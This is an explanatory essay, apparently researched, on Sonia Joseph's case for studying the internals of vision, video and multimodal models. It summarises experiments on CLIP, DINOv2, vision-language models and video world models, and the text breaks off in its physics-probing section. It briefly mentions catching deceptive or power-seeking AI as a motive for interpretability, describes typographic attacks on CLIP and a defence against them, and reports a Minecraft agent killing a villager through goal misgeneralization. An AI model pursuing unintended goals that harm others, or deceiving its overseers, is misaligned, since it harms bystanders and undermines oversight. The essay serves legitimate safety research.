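# Sonia Joseph's case for interpretability research beyond language models

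## The argument and the objection that it comes too early

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. In recent years, most of them have worked on language models. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher, argues that they also have to study the internals of models of images, video and mixed inputs, and that AI safety depends on this work.

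Joseph is a PhD candidate at McGill University and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. She writes in *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* (2024) that she spent a summer studying vision models at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and then joined FAIR, Meta's basic research laboratory, as a visiting researcher on video generation. On her web page, she now describes herself as a researcher on FAIR's JEPA team, which works on video world models, and as the leader of Meta's interpretability community.

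People who worry about AI safety want to look inside networks because behaviour alone can mislead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has complained that nobody had solid real-world evidence of deceit or power-seeking in AI models, because nobody could catch a model "red-handed" thinking about either. That left theoretical arguments, which some people find compelling and others laughable. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes the hope of finding the circuits responsible for dishonesty, hallucination or bias and redesigning them.

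### Some vocabulary, and some history

Nearly every model in this debate is a transformer. A transformer splits its input into pieces, turns each piece into a long list of numbers, and sends these lists through a stack of layers. For text, the pieces are words or parts of words. A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and treats them in roughly the same way. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions using weights computed separately for each input. The layer then adds its output to its input. Researchers call the resulting running total the residual stream, and it is a natural place to look for what the model has computed so far.

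A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "cat ear" or "moving left". A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out one identifiable computation.

The simplest way to look for a feature is a linear probe, a classifier or regression that researchers train on the model's internal activity to test what they can read from it. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers use activation patching, in which they copy internal activity from one run of the model into another and see which part changes the output. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (2024), Joseph did this with a vision transformer and found a single attention head, late in the network, where patching switched the answer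 from tabby cat to Border collie. The head had been collecting information from the image patches that showed the cat's ears and face. Joseph left open whether it plays the same part for other pictures of cats and dogs, so the result does not yet establish a circuit.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also train sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large learned set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable property. Steering means changing the internal activity along chosen directions to change what the model does, for instance by turning up one of these features. A world model is a learned system that internally represents how an environment behaves, for use in prediction or planning.

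Research on circuits began with image models. Between March 2020 and April 2021, Chris Olah and colleagues published a series of articles in the online journal Distill, largely about InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. They found units that respond to curves or floppy dog ears, and traced the connections through which later layers combine such parts into whole objects. Thomas Fel, a vision researcher who has written papers with Joseph, told the Kempner Institute in *A Beautiful Puzzle* that he remembered reading a Distill post and finding it beautiful. The first transformer circuits paper, which studied language models, came out in December 2021, and most of the field then turned to them.

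So Joseph is partly asking researchers to return to vision models, but those models have changed. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Vision transformers have since largely replaced convolutional networks, and they are harder to interpret because more of their neurons mix unrelated concepts and because attention obscures where information flows.

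### The argument of March 2024

Joseph's post announced Prisma, an open-source toolkit for studying vision models, and the argument takes up only a few sentences of it. In steps, it runs like this:

1. Frontier models are multimodal, meaning that they handle more than text. Joseph named OpenAI's video generator Sora, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3, all then recent.
2. Artificial general intelligence, when it comes, will have multimodal capabilities too.
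3. Interpretability of language models has firm concepts, many papers and a thriving community, while research on other modalities lags behind.
4. Therefore building up the field for other modalities is "crucial for safety and alignment".

The claim about frontier models was true in 2024 and is more obviously true now. *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text*, a researcher's blog post, gives the example of Google's Veo 3, a single model that generates video with matching dialogue and sound effects. Meta released a video world model, V-JEPA 2, in June 2025 and told SiliconANGLE (2025) that robots in its laboratories could use it to reach for an object, pick it up and put it down somewhere new. Any description of general intelligence is still a forecast, but companies are building systems like these.

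The lag is also real, though it has narrowed. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) reports a "substantial gap" between what researchers understand of language models and what they understand of multimodal ones. William Rudman of Brown University makes the same point in the abstract of a talk, *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*. As late as July 2026, Joseph and colleagues presented *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) as the first mechanistic study of physical quantities inside large video encoders. The field is young, but it now exists. A major computer vision conference held a workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision in 2025, and Joseph contributed to four of its papers.

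Even if all of this is true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Many multimodal systems are vision-language models, which connect a language model to an image encoder so that it can answer questions about pictures. If such a system schemes against its users, the scheming may well happen in the language model, and people who study only language models would then be studying the right part. The argument needs the further premise that some danger arises in the parts that process images or video, or that methods developed for language models will fail on those parts. The 2024 post does not supply this premise. It is much easier to believe for a robot that plans with a video model than for a chatbot that accepts photographs.

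### Feasibility before breadth

The first serious criticism came from a commenter under the post, who objected to the word "crucial". The commenter wrote that nobody had yet done anything useful with mechanistic interpretability, in any domain or for any task, so it was odd to call branching out crucial. They compared it to saying that research on building fusion plants cannot deal only with the United States, because many countries will need them. That would be true, but the difficulty is getting a fusion plant to work at all.

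The commenter twice called the research a reasonable bet on diversification but objected to its priority. The commenter also asked why there would be a method that solves the problem for language but fails for vision, a question that deserves an answer.

Joseph replied that she mostly agreed, that she and her critic both seemed to favour diverse and speculative research, and that the criticism might shape how she presented the project from then on. Another reader defended the word, arguing that interpretability exists to demystify models, whether or not it brings tangible results. This reader added that it had already explained in-context learning, the way a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. After two sceptical replies, the reader claimed only that researchers were "not completely in the dark".

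One reply in that exchange reasonably argued that anyone who wants interpretability to detect or remove misalignment in very powerful future systems should show that it can already solve a roughly analogous problem better than existing methods, at least on a test bed. The reply said that interpretability in a loose sense often meets this standard, but that mechanistic interpretability "basically never does". This distinction depends on defining mechanistic interpretability narrowly, as work that starts from neurons and circuits and builds up to an account of the whole. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue among researchers from a few months earlier, raises the same doubt. One participant called current work "very far from being useful", chiefly because it explained so little of what models can do, but allowed that a new field can become useful gradually.

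The field has made progress since then, but less than enthusiasts hoped. Neel Nanda, who collaborated on Joseph's post and runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he had given up hope of completely reverse-engineering models. In Wiblin's summary, Nanda had moved from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". There were real successes by then, but simple linear probes had beaten more complex techniques, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had invested the most effort in, had not lived up to expectations.

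Elsewhere, practical results are scattered. Researchers have used circuits made of sparse autoencoder features to remove gender-related bias from a text classifier. Joseph mentions this application but calls the approach largely blue-sky research. One of the more tangible products is an image tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* describes how the tool lets people generate and edit pictures by manipulating the internal features of a diffusion model, a network that makes an image by removing noise step by step. This is the company's own account, and the tool is a practical use of interpretability, though one far removed from catching a deceptive model.

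The narrow form of the objection has held up fairly well. The tool that works best, the probe, is also the least mechanistic. It reads out one quantity without explaining any computation, so it would barely count as mechanistic under the strict definition. The comparison to fusion has held up less well. A fusion plant that yields no net power is useless, but interpretability has produced partial tools that do some jobs, so it is sensible to ask which models those tools work on.

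The 2024 post omits an argument that seems stronger than those it makes. Wiblin's summary lists a second basic approach that proved surprisingly effective, reading a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before an answer. A video encoder writes out no reasoning, so researchers can learn what it has represented about a scene only from its internal activity and its outputs. They therefore lack the easy alternative to interpretability that exists for language models.

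There are now a few answers to the commenter's question of why a method should work for language and fail for vision. Causal methods such as activation patching usually compare a run on a normal input with a run on a corrupted one. With text, the researcher can swap a name and leave the rest of the sentence alone. It is much less clear what the matching change to a photograph would be. Rudman blames the neglect of multimodal models on this lack of good ways to corrupt an image, and proposes one later in the talk. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) reports a different failure, found by Neo and colleagues in vision-language models. They used a standard gradient-based method to pick out the input pieces that mattered most for recognising an object, and deleted them. For a wide range of deletions, deleting the pieces that belonged to the object hurt the models more,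 so the standard method had picked out the wrong pieces. Both cases show that adapting language methods to images takes work, but not that it is impossible, and the gradient method is older than mechanistic interpretability and not part of it. The commenter had conceded that one should check for obstacles of this kind.

### Images as an easier place to learn

A second commenter offered Joseph a better argument than the one in the post. Some insights may hold for every kind of model but be easier to discover in image models. If so, work on images is useful even to someone who cares only about language. The objection about feasibility is also weaker, because studying image models could help make interpretability feasible.

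The commenter's first reason was that an image generator such as Stable Diffusion does impressive things but is tiny by the standards of language models, so there is less to explain and a smaller gap between the toy models that researchers can take apart and the real ones they care about. The second was that image models offer cases where the right answer is known exactly. An autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then restores it, should return the picture it received. Some networks store a single three-dimensional scene in their weights, and a researcher can build the scene in modelling software, train the network on views of it and compare any output with the original. Language offers no such cases, because nobody knows what probability a perfect model would give to the next word, so researchers can judge only roughly whether an internal part moves the prediction in a sensible direction.

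The other reason is that language may seem more transparent than it is. Researchers looking for circuits tend to start from a named concept, such as the indirect object of a sentence. The commenter invented the word "frobnoloid" for a category that is useful to a model but that people have never named, and pointed out that nobody looks for the frobnoloid circuit. Yet much of what makes language models good may consist of such categories. Images come with fewer ready-made concepts. Looking at the output of an image generator, the commenter kept noticing skills they could recognise but not name. Researchers who have to deal with unnamed features in image models might learn how to deal with them in language models too.

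The best support for Joseph's argument is the field's early history. The vocabulary of features and circuits came from work on InceptionV1, an image model, and people carried it over to language models, where it still organises the field. Since then, methods have mostly moved from language models to vision. Joseph modelled Prisma on TransformerLens, a toolkit for language models, and took many of its techniques from there. Goodfire's image editor uses sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers developed mainly on language models. In 2024 Joseph named one vision method that she would like to see people try on language models, TextSpan, which describes the attention heads of an image encoder in English phrases.

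The point about size concerns generators and autoencoders, as the commenter said. But much of the work on vision, including Joseph's, began with classifiers and encoders, where nobody has an exact target for what the internal activity should be. Part of the early success with images may also come from human vision, because people can see at once what the pictures that excite a neuron have in common. That helps with features such as floppy ears but does little for frobnoloids, which by definition nobody recognises. So the argument supports work on certain image models, but its most attractive promise, lessons about nameless features, has not yet been fulfilled.

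### Language as the special case

Joseph extended the point about concepts. She suggested that language may be a subcase of something more general, whereas many people in the field assume that other modalities will be an extension or a subcase of language. She compared this to mathematics, where school algebra deals with numbers and abstract algebra deals with any system of objects that obeys certain rules, including numbers.

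Joseph argues that language is built on perception, and that culture and habit have shaped it to divide the world into pieces people find convenient. English is only one way of dividing it. A model that learns from text therefore receives a world already divided in human terms, and in Joseph's phrase the deck is "already largely stacked in our favor". A model that learns from raw perception lacks this help. Bees see ultraviolet light, turtles navigate by magnetic fields, and future AI systems may have sensors for which people have no vocabulary. A method that can explain what such a system has learned should also explain a language model, but a method tuned to language might not explain that system.

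Two existing models make the idea more concrete. CLIP is a pair of image and text encoders, trained so that matching pictures and captions get similar internal vectors. DINO learns from images alone, without labels. Joseph suspected that DINO is freer of human bias than CLIP and harder to understand for the same reason, which could be an advantage or a safety problem depending on the setting. The 2024 post lists a related open question, whether CLIP is easier to interpret than a vision transformer trained on a fixed list of categories, and calls the view that it is an "unproven intuition". An experiment could settle this. If training on captions made no difference to how readable a model is, that would cast doubt on Joseph's account of why language models are readable.

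The direct evidence is mixed. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar, Joseph and colleagues (2025) studied language models that receive images through an adapter, a small network that translates the image encoder's output into the format of word pieces. They found that the visual information matches the language model's own features poorly in the early layers and lines up with them only from the middle layers onwards. This seems to count against Joseph's inversion, since the model uses some of the same features for language and pictures. But researchers train an adapter to produce output that a language model can use. Anything the image encoder represents that has no equivalent in language would therefore tend to be lost in translation, and the experiment would not detect the loss.

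A finding from Anthropic has a similar limit. Willison (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, quotes the company's report that one feature in a language model activates for eyes in a face made of keyboard characters, in the code of a vector drawing, and in prose in several languages. The concept carries across very different forms, but all of them are text, and people already had the word "eye".

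The study of video encoders supports Joseph's case. According to Joseph's summary of the result for a talk, researchers have to steer dozens of directions at once, far more than a language model usually requires, to change the direction of motion that a probe reads from a video encoder. *Symbolic Language, Embodied Worlds*, a dissertation in communication (Jiang, 2026), also starts from the view that language and perception work with fundamentally different kinds of representation. But these differences support only the weaker half of Joseph's claim, because two things can differ a great deal without either being a special case of the other. The comparison with algebra holds only if someone finds general principles from which the methods for language follow, and nobody seems to have done that.

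Joseph's claim is also in tension with the second commenter's frobnoloid argument. If language models are full of categories that have no name, as that argument holds, then they don't fully preserve the human division of the world in their training text, and language loses some of its privileged status. Both claims can be true if the text comes divided into human categories and the model recombines them into stranger ones. But then language and perception differ only in degree.

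Joseph called these ideas "intuitions pending formalization" and mentioned a draft essay that she could share soon. Later in 2024, after she moved to Meta, her tone was firmer. In *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities* she described herself as "pretty bearish on prioritizing LLM research over research of other modalities", and added that FAIR took the same view. She wrote the post for readers near FAIR, and warned the safety community that its section on circuit-based methods was more sceptical in tone than it would have been for them. She also promised an essay on why it is a mistake to treat multimodal interpretability as an extension of language interpretability. In mid-2026 her Alignment Forum page listed only the March 2024 post, and her LessWrong profile showed comments but no such essay, though it may have been published elsewhere. Without it, the fullest statement of her case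 is still a reply in a comment thread. In another reply, she calls a single framework for every modality "the north star" and expects it to take the work of many groups.

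## How vision models differ from language models inside

Vision models and language models have mostly the same parts, and interpretability methods for language models should carry over to the parts they share. The models differ mainly in how they take in input, how they produce output, and in which directions attention can move information.

### From pixels to a label

A vision transformer with patches 32 pixels square cuts a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, a common input size, into 49 patches in seven rows of seven. Each patch consists of 3,072 numbers, because each of its 1,024 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value. The model multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix, the linear projection, to get a shorter vector, typically of 768 numbers in the mid-sized models common in this research. It then adds another learned vector that encodes the patch's position in the image.

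The model also puts one extra position, the CLS token, in front of the patches. This token starts as the same vector for every image and collects information from the patches as it moves through the network. The resulting 50 positions pass through a stack of blocks, often twelve. Each block has an attention layer and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. At the end, a classifier uses the CLS token to produce 1,000 scores, or logits, one for each category in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

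In the attention layer, each head computes a weighted average for every position i:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is a vector computed from position j, and the weights αᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1 for each i. With 50 positions, the weights form a 50 × 50 grid with 2,500 entries. With patches 16 pixels wide, there are 196 patches and 197 positions, so the grid has 38,809 entries, more than 15 times as many. Smaller patches make a model more accurate, but the model needs more computation and its attention is harder to inspect.

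### What the differences do to the tools

Joseph described vision interpretability as language interpretability "in a fun-house mirror". Her 2024 post lists several distortions, some more serious than others.

One difference is that attention in vision models runs both ways. In a typical language model, a word can draw only on itself and earlier words. In a standard vision transformer, every image patch can draw on every other patch, and it can be unclear which way information is flowing. This breaks the usual definition of an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever followed it. Image patches have no earlier or later, so anyone who looks for induction heads in a vision model must first decide what would count as one. Activation patching doesn't depend on order, so it still works if the researcher has two suitable images to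 compare.

A vision classifier also makes only one prediction, from the CLS token, whereas a language model predicts the next word at every position. Researchers who trace an answer back through the network can start from the CLS token instead of the last word. But the patches have no predictions to read, because the model isn't trained to make any from them.

Images have no fixed vocabulary, which is harder to work around. Researchers studying language models often use the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to activity from an earlier layer to see which word the model would predict. This works because the model has a fixed vocabulary, of about 50,000 word pieces in Joseph's example. A yellow patch on a goldfinch, however, might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". ImageNet's 1,000 categories can serve as a poor substitute. In one of Joseph's pictures,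 the model labelled some children "abaya", a kind of robe.

Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) found the logit lens easy to apply to vision transformers but too crude for what these models represent. Their method, described in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, uses an image generator to turn the contribution of a single part of the network into a picture instead of words. A person still has to interpret the picture, but the method does not force the contribution into one of 1,000 categories.

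Vision models also differ from one another in patch size and training objective, which are smaller complications. A large patch may hold a whole ear and a small one only its tip, so counts "per patch" from different models are hard to compare. Most language models learn to predict the next word, but vision models may learn from category labels, from captions as CLIP does, from unlabelled images as DINO does, or by filling in hidden patches. A result for one vision model may therefore not hold for another, though no technique fails because of these different objectives.

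### The demonstrations of 2024

Joseph got her first results by applying language-model interpretability tools to vision models. She used the logit lens on every image patch, feeding each patch to the classifier as if it were the CLS token, without retraining. For a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the classifier labeled the cat's patches "cat" and the toilet's patches "toilet". These labels formed a rough segmentation map, which divides an image into objects, even though the model had only learned to give a whole picture one label. Joseph noted that Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt had reported something similar in CLIP.

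The map is rough in places, and it labels the middle of a green apple as a bagel. Joseph also ran the lens layer by layer. Just before block 9 it identified the cat as an animal but labelled it a dog, and it labelled it a cat only before block 10. This may not mean that the model's classification changed between those layers. When a commenter remarked on how badly the lens did in early layers, Joseph replied that the layers might not encode information in the same coordinates, and that the readings "may be misleading". She proposed checking them with the tuned lens, which trains a separate readout for each layer.

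The attention heads in the first layer had geometric patterns. Joseph named a corner head, an edges head and a modulus head, which picks out rows or columns. The model receives the patches as one long list, so it must have learned this geometry in training, which the position vectors make possible. Joseph observed the attention patterns but did not test what the heads contribute to the model's answer.

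In a causal test, Joseph changed the model's prediction from tabby cat to Border collie by replacing the output of head 4 in layer 11, only at the CLS token. Layer 11 is at the end of the network, so the experiment showed where evidence about cats reaches the decision, but it explains little about how the model recognises a cat's ear. Still, activation patching carried over from language models with hardly any change.

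### Counting features in CLIP

By 2025, Joseph and her collaborators had moved from single examples to measurements, mostly with sparse autoencoders. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, write the activity x at one position as

x = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) nⱼ + b + ε(x)

Each nⱼ is a fixed vector of length 1 that represents one feature, and fⱼ(x) is how strongly that feature is active. b is a constant vector, and ε(x) is what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training makes ε(x) small while keeping most of the fⱼ at zero, either by penalizing their total size or by keeping only the k largest. For CLIP, the team expanded 768 numbers into 49,152 possible features.

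The formula is the same as for language models, but the resulting counts were not. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, report about 500 or more active features per image patch, against 12 to 74 per word piece in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Patches near the centre of the image had more active features than those at the edges. The team offered four possible explanations:

- Images may simply contain more information than text.
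- CLIP has only 50 positions, against 1,024 for GPT-2, so each patch may have to carry more.
- Patches and the CLS token do different jobs and may need different numbers of features.
- The training methods come from language and may suit images badly.

The team's tables suggest that the last explanation accounts for much of the gap. For the CLS token at layer 10, an autoencoder with the size penalty used 534 features and captured 74% of the variation in the activity. One restricted to 64 features captured 86%, so the larger count came from the autoencoder rather than the CLS token. The feature count for patches seems harder to reduce without losing information. At layer 5, a tenfold stronger penalty cut the active features in the MLP's output from 1,841 to 368, but it also cut the share of variation captured from 98% to 77%.

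Evidence from another model weakens the claim further. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), including Joseph, studied DINOv2, a successor to DINO, in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They allowed only eight active features per position and still captured over 88% of the variation. The comparison with CLIP isn't clean, because DINOv2 has smaller patches and a different training objective, and the team used a different kind of autoencoder. But the result shows that vision models don't always need hundreds of features per patch.

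*Prisma* also reports that replacing a model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction sometimes improved the model's predictions, perhaps because the reconstruction removes noise, though Joseph and colleagues left the cause open. The effect is tiny. In the last layer of CLIP, the loss, a measure of prediction error, fell from 6.762 to 6.758. Uniform guessing among 1,000 categories would give 6.908, so this measure barely reflects CLIP's ability. The result for DINO is more convincing, with the loss falling from 1.885 to 1.869 at best.

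### Steering CLIP

A feature is more useful if changing it changes the output in a predictable way. To measure this, Joseph and colleagues compared each image with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, using CLIP's text encoder, and turned the similarities into probabilities. They then set one feature to a high value across all patches and recomputed the probabilities. A feature's steerability is the squared change in probability, summed over the words and averaged over images. If a feature moves all the probability evenly onto n words, it scores about 1/n. The threshold of 0.10 therefore picks out features that concentrate their effect on roughly ten words or fewer.

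In the deeper layers, 10–15% of features passed. In layer 11, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features passed, and about 100 of these put all the probability on a single word, such as "dragon". A feature with a low score can still be meaningful. One promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", apparently because the vocabulary had no word for its concept.

Ordinary neurons were steerable in about the same proportion as autoencoder features. The autoencoder's advantage is that it supplies 64 times as many units to try. In samples of a quarter of the units at layer 11, features gave access to about 550 words and neurons to about 50. Each sampled neuron therefore reached more words on average than each sampled feature, because the features covered only eleven times as many words with 64 times as many units.

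The team then tried to remove unwanted features. They looked for features that were more active on images with a distracting property than on images without it, set them to zero, and tested CLIP again. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to classify gender without being misled by blond hair. Accuracy for the group CLIP classified least accurately rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and overall accuracy rose slightly. On Waterbirds, where the background can give a false clue to the type of bird, accuracy for the worst group rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%. When the team accepted losses of up to four percentage points in other groups, worst-group accuracy reached 86.7% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds. Removing random features did almost nothing, so the method had found relevant ones, but the Waterbirds result was still below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

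Typographic attacks are closer to a safety problem. Someone writes "tiger" on a picture of something else, and CLIP classifies the picture as a tiger. Turning off 495 features, about 1% of the total, made CLIP more resistant to these attacks but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 0.7 percentage points. The table compares this with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that inserts a learned token into the text that CLIP matches against the image. The figures are the share of attacked images that CLIP classified correctly on three test sets.

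| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Alone, the autoencoder beat the earlier defence on one of three sets, by one point, although the abstract claims state-of-the-art performance. The clearest gain came from combining the two. Even so, the result is a modest example that supports Joseph's argument, because the weakness arises in the part of a system that processes images and researchers can reduce it by working on that part.

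Later studies found limits to this kind of steering. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that steering CLIP can make it perform worse when the autoencoder reconstructs the images poorly, and its method turns steering off then. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that steering an image generator with ordinary autoencoder features tended to produce noisier pictures than steering with a modified design.

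### Directions or regions

Sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption that a feature is a direction, and that a model represents an input as the sum of a few nearly perpendicular directions. Fel and colleagues used a dictionary of 32,000 features to test how well these assumptions hold for DINOv2.

Some of the features the researchers found have no obvious parallel in text. For many ImageNet categories, one of the most important features was active everywhere except on the object. For a rabbit, it responded to the patches around the rabbit and stopped responding when the researchers masked the rabbit out. A heat map of such an "Elsewhere" feature would wrongly suggest that the model relies on the background. These features are possible because attention runs in both directions, so any patch can receive information about an object anywhere else in the image. Hundreds of other features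 appeared only in the registers, which are extra blank positions that belong to no patch, and responded to properties of the whole picture such as lighting or motion blur.

The features were also less independent than the standard assumption requires. Many formed clusters, and some pairs pointed in opposite directions, such as the features for white shirts and black shirts. Three features that encode left, right and bottom were active across the whole dataset. Part of the clustering may come from the method, which requires every feature to be a blend of activity that occurred in the model.

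Fel and colleagues proposed that concepts are regions around landmarks, which they call archetypes. An image patch might be partly rabbit among the animals, partly brown among the colours and partly fluffy among the textures. Within each group, the model takes a weighted average of the archetypes, with positive weights that add up to 1, and then it adds the groups' averages together. Attention does the same arithmetic, since each head computes a weighted average and the layer sums the heads. If the hypothesis is right, steering along a direction works only up to a point, after which the activity leaves the region where it has meaning.

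The authors call their evidence preliminary. Ten archetypes per image reconstructed the patches better than the sparse autoencoder did, but the comparison favored the archetypes because they were specific to each image, while the same autoencoder was used for all images. The mathematical argument also applies to language models, since they too use attention with several heads. The hypothesis is therefore weak evidence that vision models differ from language models, and it fits better with Joseph's hope for a theory that covers both.

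### Where pictures enter a language model

Two studies led by Constantin Venhoff and co-authored by Joseph examined what happens when a language model receives an image. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, the team connected CLIP to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google language model, by training only a linear adapter between them. Because the language model was unchanged, the team could use existing sparse autoencoders for it to test whether image information took the form of language features.

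Researchers measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed activity at the image positions, how many features were active, and whether the descriptions of the strongest features matched the picture, as judged by GPT-4o. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. The autoencoders, a tool from language research, revealed this where the logit lens could not have, because the logit lens is informative only in late layers, where activity already resembles the model's output.

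Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) showed in *Too Late to Recall* that the mismatch in the early layers can have practical consequences. Joseph gave feedback and helped with the manuscript. The team asked 14 vision-language models factual questions about things in pictures, such as who invented the object shown, and asked the same questions in text that named the object. They scored each model on 1,000 questions, all about pictures it had identified correctly. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures. Accuracy fell from 44% to 28% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 68% to 56% for Pixtral-Large. Some of the other drops were small, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's two-point drop could easily be chance.

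The proposed explanation is timing. Language models look up facts about a named thing largely in their early MLP layers. A model given a picture must first identify what the picture shows, and if it does so only in the middle layers, processing has already passed the layers where the lookup happens.

Three experiments support this. First, the team estimated which layers mattered for the answer by adding noise to the image positions, or to the name in the text version. Using noise avoids having to find a matching change to the photograph. Early and late layers both mattered with text, but only middle-to-late layers mattered in three LLaVA models with pictures. Second, linear probes could reliably identify the pictured object only from the middle-to-late layers of the LLaVA models, but could do so from every layer of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lose little or no accuracy with pictures.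 Third, the team copied early MLP outputs from the text-only model into the LLaVA models, on questions that only the text-only model had answered correctly. This corrected 35% of the errors, compared with 16% when they copied to random positions. The missing lookup therefore explains part of the accuracy gap, but much of it remains unexplained.

The techniques all came from language research, and they worked. But researchers who gave these models only text would have found a functioning mechanism for recalling facts and missed the fault. Gemma-3-12B, which was trained on images and text together from the start, did equally well with both, so the fault is avoidable.

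Asking the models to reason in writing before answering often helped, presumably because they then wrote down the name of the pictured thing. Pixtral-Large rose from 56% to 71%, almost matching its text-only counterpart given the same instructions, but LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the weakest models, dropped one point.

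## Video world models and embodied agents

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models: Toward Safe Embodied AI* gives a reason to think that danger arises in the parts of a system that process images or video, which Joseph's 2024 post did not. In the abstract of this later paper, she and her colleagues argue that physical agents fail differently from language models, because misjudging trajectory, force or contact can do immediate, irreversible harm. Such agents increasingly rely on video world models to perceive a scene and predict what will happen in it. Developers should therefore know what physical structure these models represent, but researchers have mostly studied them from the outside, by scoring them on benchmarks.

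Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson make the same case on the Effective Altruism Forum, and add that a physical body may make a system harder to shut off, confine or roll back to an earlier version. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) also calls the potential for harm direct and immediate, but one of its examples, that a robot should not hand a hot cup of coffee to a child, shows a limit of Joseph's argument. A robot that does so may have tracked the cup perfectly and lacked only the common sense that children get burned, which it could as easily have learned from text. Knowing how a model represents motion would therefore help with only some physical dangers.

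### A Minecraft agent and a villager

Joseph's first work on an agent was on VPT, which plays the video game Minecraft from the screen image, using keyboard and mouse actions. VPT learned first from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then by trial and reward for over 230,000 in-game hours. Its final task was to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a long series of steps starting with chopping down a tree. VPT succeeds in about 2% of episodes.

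In *Mining the Diamond Miner* (2023), Joseph and three colleagues found an attention head tied to attacking, the action that also chops wood. Removing the head barely affected the agent's performance. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues continued the work in *Interpretability in Action* (2024), and Joseph advised the team and contributed code. They studied how VPT keeps track of a task that takes three to ten minutes when its memory covers only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. It attended mainly to the last three or four frames and to a few older ones, such as the moment when a block broke. The agent may use the older frames to track which stage it has reached, though the team called this speculative. When they wiped the memory at every step, VPT barely managed to chop a single log.

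They also switched off each of the 8,192 outputs of the attention heads, one at a time. This changed the agent's actions only when the agent was already uncertain. When the probability of attacking was close to 0% or 100%, switching off any single output made no difference.

The team knew that vision models often recognise objects by misleading cues, so they looked for villagers in brown clothes standing under leaves. VPT sometimes attacked these villagers but stopped when they ran away. For their best-known result, the team fenced a villager in with invisible blocks and put leaves and logs overhead. In roughly 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which took about 20 punches.

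Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in an unfamiliar situation. It might be simpler to call it a mistake of perception, since VPT was still gathering wood and mistook the villager for a tree trunk. Either way, the fault involves what the agent sees, and nobody would have found it by studying a language model. The researchers found it by guessing at a weakness and testing the agent's behaviour, without using interpretability.

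Their attempted fix showed that they understood the agent only crudely. VPT nearly always gives the attack action a very high probability when it chops a tree, so they blocked any attack with a probability below 99%. The agent then left the villager alone and made a wooden pickaxe, but got stuck trying to dig through grass. The team also studied only one trained copy of one agent, and retraining it from a different random start might have produced different mistakes.

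### Where physics becomes readable

The physics study that Joseph and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 is about perception rather than action. They examined two kinds of video encoder, VideoMAE-v2 and three sizes of V-JEPA 2. Both learn from videos with parts hidden. VideoMAE-v2 learns to restore the missing pixels, while V-JEPA 2 learns to predict an internal representation of the missing parts, so it doesn't have to reproduce every visual detail. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out the drawback that V-JEPA 2 produces no picture for researchers to check.

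Researchers already had behavioural evidence that this kind of training teaches a model some physics. According to *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), the original V-JEPA consistently distinguished videos that obey the laws of physics from ones that break them, while multimodal language models and comparable models that predict pixels scored around chance.

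Joseph and colleagues looked for the layer where this ability appears. They used IntPhys, a set of matched videos in which an object may vanish, a cube may turn into a cone, or a moving object may suddenly reverse. The possible and impossible versions differ at only one frame, so colour and texture don't distinguish them. At every layer, the team averaged activity over all patches and trained a linear probe to tell the two versions apart.

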